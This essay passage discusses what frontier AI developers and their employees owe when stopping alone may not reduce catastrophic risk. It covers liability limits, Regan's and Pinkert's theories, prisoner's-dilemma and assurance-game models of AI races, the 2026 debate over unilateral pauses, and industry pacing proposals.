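Damages deter a company only if it expects to pay them. If everyone dies, nobody can sue, no court can hear the case, and the company no longer exists. A developer that considered only its legal costs would therefore have no reason to avoid causing extinction.

The problem arises even in disasters far smaller than extinction, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss from damages is at most 1 percent of its value, or $5 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could cover.

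To close this gap, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay before a catastrophe that might leave no one to sue it. This would work only if dangerous systems tended to cause smaller accidents first, and if judges could estimate how close each accident had come to catastrophe.

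Otherwise the law has to act before the harm, through rules about what companies may build or through orders like those in the Dutch cases. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Like the judges in *Shell*, a judge asked to stop one developer in advance would have to consider whether its rivals would take its place. A government that limited all developers at once would largely avoid that question, at least for companies within its reach.

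## What a developer owes when stopping alone may not help

No government has yet limited how fast all the leading developers may go, so each still has to decide what to do about the others. Suppose a developer believes, on good evidence, that stopping alone would achieve nothing or make the catastrophe more likely. Even if that belief excuses the developer for continuing today, it may still owe something to the people it puts at risk. Two philosophers have tried to say what people in this position owe.

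### Doing one's part with whoever is willing

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) starts from a problem for act consequentialism. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the outcome is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one does, it is worth 0. Suppose neither pushes. Either one would have made things worse by pushing alone, so each has done the right thing by act-consequentialist standards, yet together they get 6 when they could have had 10. If pushing stands for stopping, these payoffs match Anthropic's warning about stopping alone.

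Regan's alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, tells each agent to do four things:

1. Be ready to join a common effort.
2. Find out who else is ready.
3. Predict what everyone else will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the willing group, given that prediction, and carry out one's own part of it.

If Whiff and Poof both follow this procedure, they both push.

Under this theory, developers don't have to make useless sacrifices, because their plan has to take account of people who won't cooperate. Suppose A and B are willing to stop and C is not. In the threshold case, where it takes two contributions to cause the catastrophe, A and B can prevent it by both holding back. In the simultaneous case they can't, because C's system is enough by itself. Their best plan may then be to work on defences against C's system or press for a law that binds C.

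In the chance case, with each developer at 10 percent, A and B can cut the total risk from 27.1 percent to 10 percent by stopping together. C's own risk would have to nearly triple to cancel that benefit. If A stops alone, an increase of less than half in each rival's risk is enough to cancel the benefit. So even if a developer has shown that stopping alone is useless, stopping with one willing rival may still reduce the risk.

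If A looks for partners and finds none, the willing group is A alone, and Regan's advice is the same as an act consequentialist's. The search for partners can also be circular. If A is willing only if B is, and B only if A is, neither can tell whether the other is willing without first settling its own position. Companies can avoid this in practice if one of them states its position first.

Felix Pinkert's *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015) concerns agents who can't improve the outcome alone. Pinkert keeps act consequentialism but adds a requirement about what the agent would do in other circumstances. Even if going on is the best A can do while B and C go on, A must also be a company that would stop if B and C were willing to. Pinkert can therefore fault a developer that would have released its system whatever the others did, even in the simultaneous case.

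Being ready to stop is not always enough, because two developers could each be sincerely prepared to stop if the other did, tell nobody, and keep racing until they cause a catastrophe. A developer that takes Pinkert's requirement seriously therefore has a reason to make its readiness known.

### Two kinds of race

How a developer should try to get its rivals to stop depends on what those rivals want. In the two tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers describe the developers' own preferences, which may differ from everyone else's interests. In the first table, each developer prefers to race whatever the other does.

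| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes on** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each gain one point by going on, whatever the other does, so both go on and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Reassuring A that B will stop doesn't help, because A would then go on and get 4. The remedy is to change the payoffs. A law with a penalty worth 1.5 points for going on would reduce A's payoffs in the bottom row to 2.5 and 0.5, making stopping better for A whatever B did.

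In the second table, each developer would stop if it could be sure that the other would.

| | B stops | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes on** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will stop with probability q, stopping is worth 4q + (1 − q) to A and going on is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so stopping is better if q is above 50 percent. Each company needs only a good reason to believe the other will stop, not the threat of a penalty. Each therefore has a duty to give the other that reason, for example by announcing its conditions for stopping and letting outsiders check.

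A developer with the preferences in the first table can't honestly blame its rivals for its decision to continue, since it would continue even if they stopped. It could still support a law that bound everyone, including itself, because it too prefers 3 to 2.

Developers and governments may not know which kind of race they are in. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, the two countries' situation is closer to the second table than to the first, and diplomats should concentrate on verification.

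### Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally

In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued publicly about whether a company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. As Alexander describes them, supporters of SURA think a company convinced of the danger must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, and that its staff should quit, whatever their role. They also think a country convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries won't. He says they have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

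Alexander supports a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments. His second choice is a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he expects a global pause to fail, and thinks that many of the ways humanity could survive depend on careful companies still being at the frontier when that happens. If campaigners persuade those companies to stop and their most worried staff to quit, nobody careful will be left to carry out the fallback plan. He also thinks that a company stopping unilaterally would make a global pause less likely.

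His fallback is Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarizes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In Buterin's summary, the careful companies first widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superhuman, they agree among themselves to pause and turn all their effort to making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

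The plan works only if the developer has a lead to use. A critic writing as CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is already following a plan of this kind and expects the company's lead to be less than a month. The leading companies' scores are nearly equal, which supports this factual objection, although a company might have a larger lead in private.

### Mowshowitz's reply

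Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best. He also agrees that the world should prepare in case a pause fails, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that the two aims conflict as much as Alexander thinks. Extreme forms of unilateral stopping could damage those preparations, but he tentatively expects reasonable forms to help them on balance. He also thinks that resigning from an AI company and explaining why is an effective way to raise the alarm.

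These are disagreements about facts, and one of them matters more than the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving if it happens and a 50 percent chance if the race continues. The overall chance of survival is then 54 percent. Now suppose that a campaign for unilateral stopping raises the chance of a pause to 15 percent but drives careful people out of the race, which lowers the chance of surviving a continued race to 45 percent. Overall survival falls to about 52 percent, so on these numbers Alexander is right to oppose the campaign.

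But if the campaign cuts the chance of surviving a race by a tenth, as in the previous example, but from 10 percent to 9, overall survival rises from 18 to 21 percent. People who think a race is nearly hopeless should therefore favor unilateral stopping much more strongly than people who put the chance of surviving one at 50 percent, even if they agree about everything else.

Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander about morality. He puts the burden of proof on the builder, who needs a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone. He says he is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results), but building such a thing seems to him wrong in roughly that way. If it is, a company could be wrong to continue even when continuing lowered the total risk, so better estimates of the odds would not be enough to decide whether it should.

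### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI-safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading developer announce it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on capabilities. The company would define the pause to suit its existing teams, which is easier than negotiating a common definition, and would adapt the definition as others joined. Its researchers would move to alignment work and products instead of losing their jobs. If the pause did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

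Alexander's definition of SURA doesn't cover this proposal, because Irving has a plan for what happens if the race continues. The proposal also lowers how likely the other developer must be to join a pause for pausing to be worthwhile. Suppose the numbers in the second table are what each company gains per month, over ten months. If both continue throughout, A gets 20. If A pauses for the first month while B continues, A gets 1 for that month. If B then joins the pause, A gets 4 a month for the remaining nine, or 37 in total. If B doesn't, A resumes and gets 2 a month, or 19 in total. A trial pause risks 1 point to gain 17, so it is worthwhile if B is more than about 6 percent likely to follow, compared with 50 percent for a developer that could never change its mind.

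This assumes that A can return to its old position after a month. A real company might lose customers or investors for good, and a rival might use the month to get permanently ahead. Irving's plan to keep the staff together would limit that damage but not remove it. A pause short enough to do the company little harm may also be too short for rivals to notice, believe and copy.

Irving argues that getting a company to promise it will stop if others do is no easier than getting it to stop first. To keep such a promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. If he is right, a developer that waits for proof of its rivals' intentions may never stop, even if it made the promise in good faith.

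### Buterin's objection and the rival analogies

Buterin's main objection is moral, and he draws it from Alexander's earlier essays. He thinks people should treat one another in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once praised logical argument as an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for everyone. Buterin sees racing for a lead as the opposite of those ideals. He accepts that Plan C comes from people trying hard to do the right thing. But he says that in practice they would follow the same policy as openly domineering technologists, who also believe they are the good side and so must get powerful AI first.

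Alexander answered that he supports win-win bargaining, so his first choice is a mutual pause. But in the passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he denies that the next step is to press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but wouldn't want one country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate it.

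In one of Pace's comparisons, Mexican drug cartels plan to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens raises an army to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In another, a country secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, and another country races to do the same first. Pace asks whether someone who has stopped the original plotters should then reward their rivals or stop them too.

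Part of the difference between the two sets of analogies is factual. Ukraine's army is unlikely to destroy Ukraine by defending it, and a nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly if somebody decides to use it. But a developer that builds a superhuman system could cause the catastrophe by accident, however good its intentions. The more likely that is, the more the careful developer resembles Pace's second army rather than Ukraine.

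The analogies also give the reader different amounts of power. Pace's Mexican government can arrest both armies, and Alexander would be glad if a real government could stop every developer. But Alexander's own analogies are about people who have no such power and have to choose a side. Pace's last example is closer to this. An employee's AI-safety company decides to build a doomsday device because it has more upstanding people than its competitor. The employee can't stop either company but can refuse to take part.

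The remaining disagreement is about how far other people's bad behaviour changes one's moral duties. Alexander judges a strategy by its likely results once bargaining has failed, whereas Buterin also asks what would happen if everyone who felt justified in using it did so. Regan's theory partly supports both views. It allows a developer to plan around rivals that refuse to cooperate, as Alexander wants, but only after seriously trying to find out whether they would cooperate. A company can't skip this step by assuming that its rivals are worse than it is, since they may well assume the same about it.

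### What developers will do alone and what only together

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause AI development. Chan and O'Brien (2026) report in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that the company wanted a system that would let developers verify that their rivals had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. Anthropic promised to help build it but gave few details.

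Amodei's September essay described three steps. The first, which Anthropic took alone, is employee-like access for outside evaluators. This makes a slowdown easier to check but doesn't slow anything by itself. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

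In November Anthropic added measures that delay its own work. Besides the six-week training delay, it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones, as Lotz reports. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it as AI progress accelerates,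 and the proposed legal minimum would delay it by about two months. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a company can bear a real commercial cost without gaining much time.

Lifland would instead start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. This plan applies the idea of Irving's conditional pause to a whole country.

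Lifland and Amodei both want to keep China from winning a race, so their moral disagreement is smaller than it looks. They differ on how long it will take to make superhuman AI safe. Lifland thinks it will need many years of slowdown, but the American lead is much shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A purely American slowdown can't last long enough if safety takes many years, but it might come close if, as Amodei believes, an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

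A pause in one country may also slow its competitors. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American algorithms to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, which is disputed.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) takes another view, arguing that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI innovation and that no single company should. This is a reasonable view about who has the authority to set a pace for everyone, but it gives a company no reason to keep going at full speed until a government acts. A leading developer that speeds up also affects the pace for everyone without voters' approval. The blueprint also gives the government limited power to slow anyone down. A federal agency would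 evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend precautions, but it could not block a release, and companies could go ahead without penalty if the agency missed its deadline.

By September OpenAI's chief executive had gone further. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though he added that pacing was not the same as stopping. He expected slowing down to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He had also told staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026).

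### Testing "we would stop if others did"

A developer that says it would stop if others did may never have to prove it. Until the others stop, outsiders can't observe whether it would too, but they can look for evidence that it means what it says.

They can first check whether the condition for pausing is public and specific. A rival can respond to "we will stop training larger models for six months if these three companies do the same", but can't do much with "we would support a global pause", because the speaker can always say that the right kind of pause hasn't come. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a more definite trigger: developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. The trigger also has to come early enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting until a model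 looks dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

Anthropic's June proposal falls short here because Anthropic says the world should have the option of pausing but doesn't say when it would use that option itself. The commitment about AI research in its safety policy is more specific, but it depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, not on its rivals agreeing to stop.

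It also matters whether anyone can verify the condition. Rivals need to know that the company has stopped, and the company needs to know the same about them. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and Anthropic has made its own promises easier to believe by admitting such evaluators first. A developer may fairly insist on verification before it stops for long, but demanding more certainty about foreign rivals than any inspection could provide would be less sincere.

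Finally, outsiders can see whether the company works to bring about the condition it has set. A developer that really wants to stop with others should be asking them to stop, and asking governments for the legal permission and inspectors that an agreement would need. If it lobbies against rules that would bring that about, it probably prefers to keep racing. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic has asked for a law to regulate the pace of all frontier development. OpenAI's blueprint asks for legal certainty so that developers can work together on safety, but its examples are sharing threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents, and do not include agreeing to slow down.

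A company could pass all these tests and still be lying, but to pass them it would have to give inspectors access and help create the conditions under which it had promised to stop. If those conditions came about, everyone would see whether it kept its promise.

A developer that passes the tests can still face objections. Someone who thinks the public's claim not to be killed rules out building a possibly lethal system will say that the developer must stop now, even if it is willing to stop later.

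### Whether staff should join, stay or leave

A developer's employees can also make the no-difference argument, and its factual premise is often more plausible for them than for the developer. A company can usually fill a vacancy from a long list of applicants, but a whole company is much harder to replace.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he joined Anthropic. He thought the technology that Anthropic and its competitors were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined anyway, to work on the character of Anthropic's models. He has since continued to argue publicly for restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he treats the ability to hold back AI capabilities as one of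 three things safe development depends on, and states that he is not speaking for Anthropic.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave the opposite advice in his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The two positions differ partly over facts, such as whether a worried employee changes the company more than it changes them. The answer probably depends on the job. An engineer who speeds up training runs adds to the danger, though someone else would otherwise have done the same. A safety researcher may find problems that a less worried replacement would miss, but may also make the company look more responsible than it is. Taking the job in order to work slowly, as George the chemist might have, is hard to keep up at a company that fires slow engineers.

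If Kutz is right, being replaceable also doesn't remove an employee's accountability for what the company releases. Staff therefore have a reason to ask whether they want to be part of the project, even if their leaving wouldn't change it.

Competition law may prevent companies from agreeing on a pause, but it is not aimed at employees who decide to resign together. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. If a company can hire and train 50 researchers a month, it can replace one who resigns in less than a day, but it would need ten months to replace 500 who left at once. Employees who think that leaving alone is futile could therefore pledge to resign once a certain number of colleagues have signed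 the same pledge.

The tests for companies also apply to their employees. Many employees say they would leave if their company became reckless. It is easier to believe those who have written down what would count as reckless, told a friend outside the company, and kept enough savings to leave.
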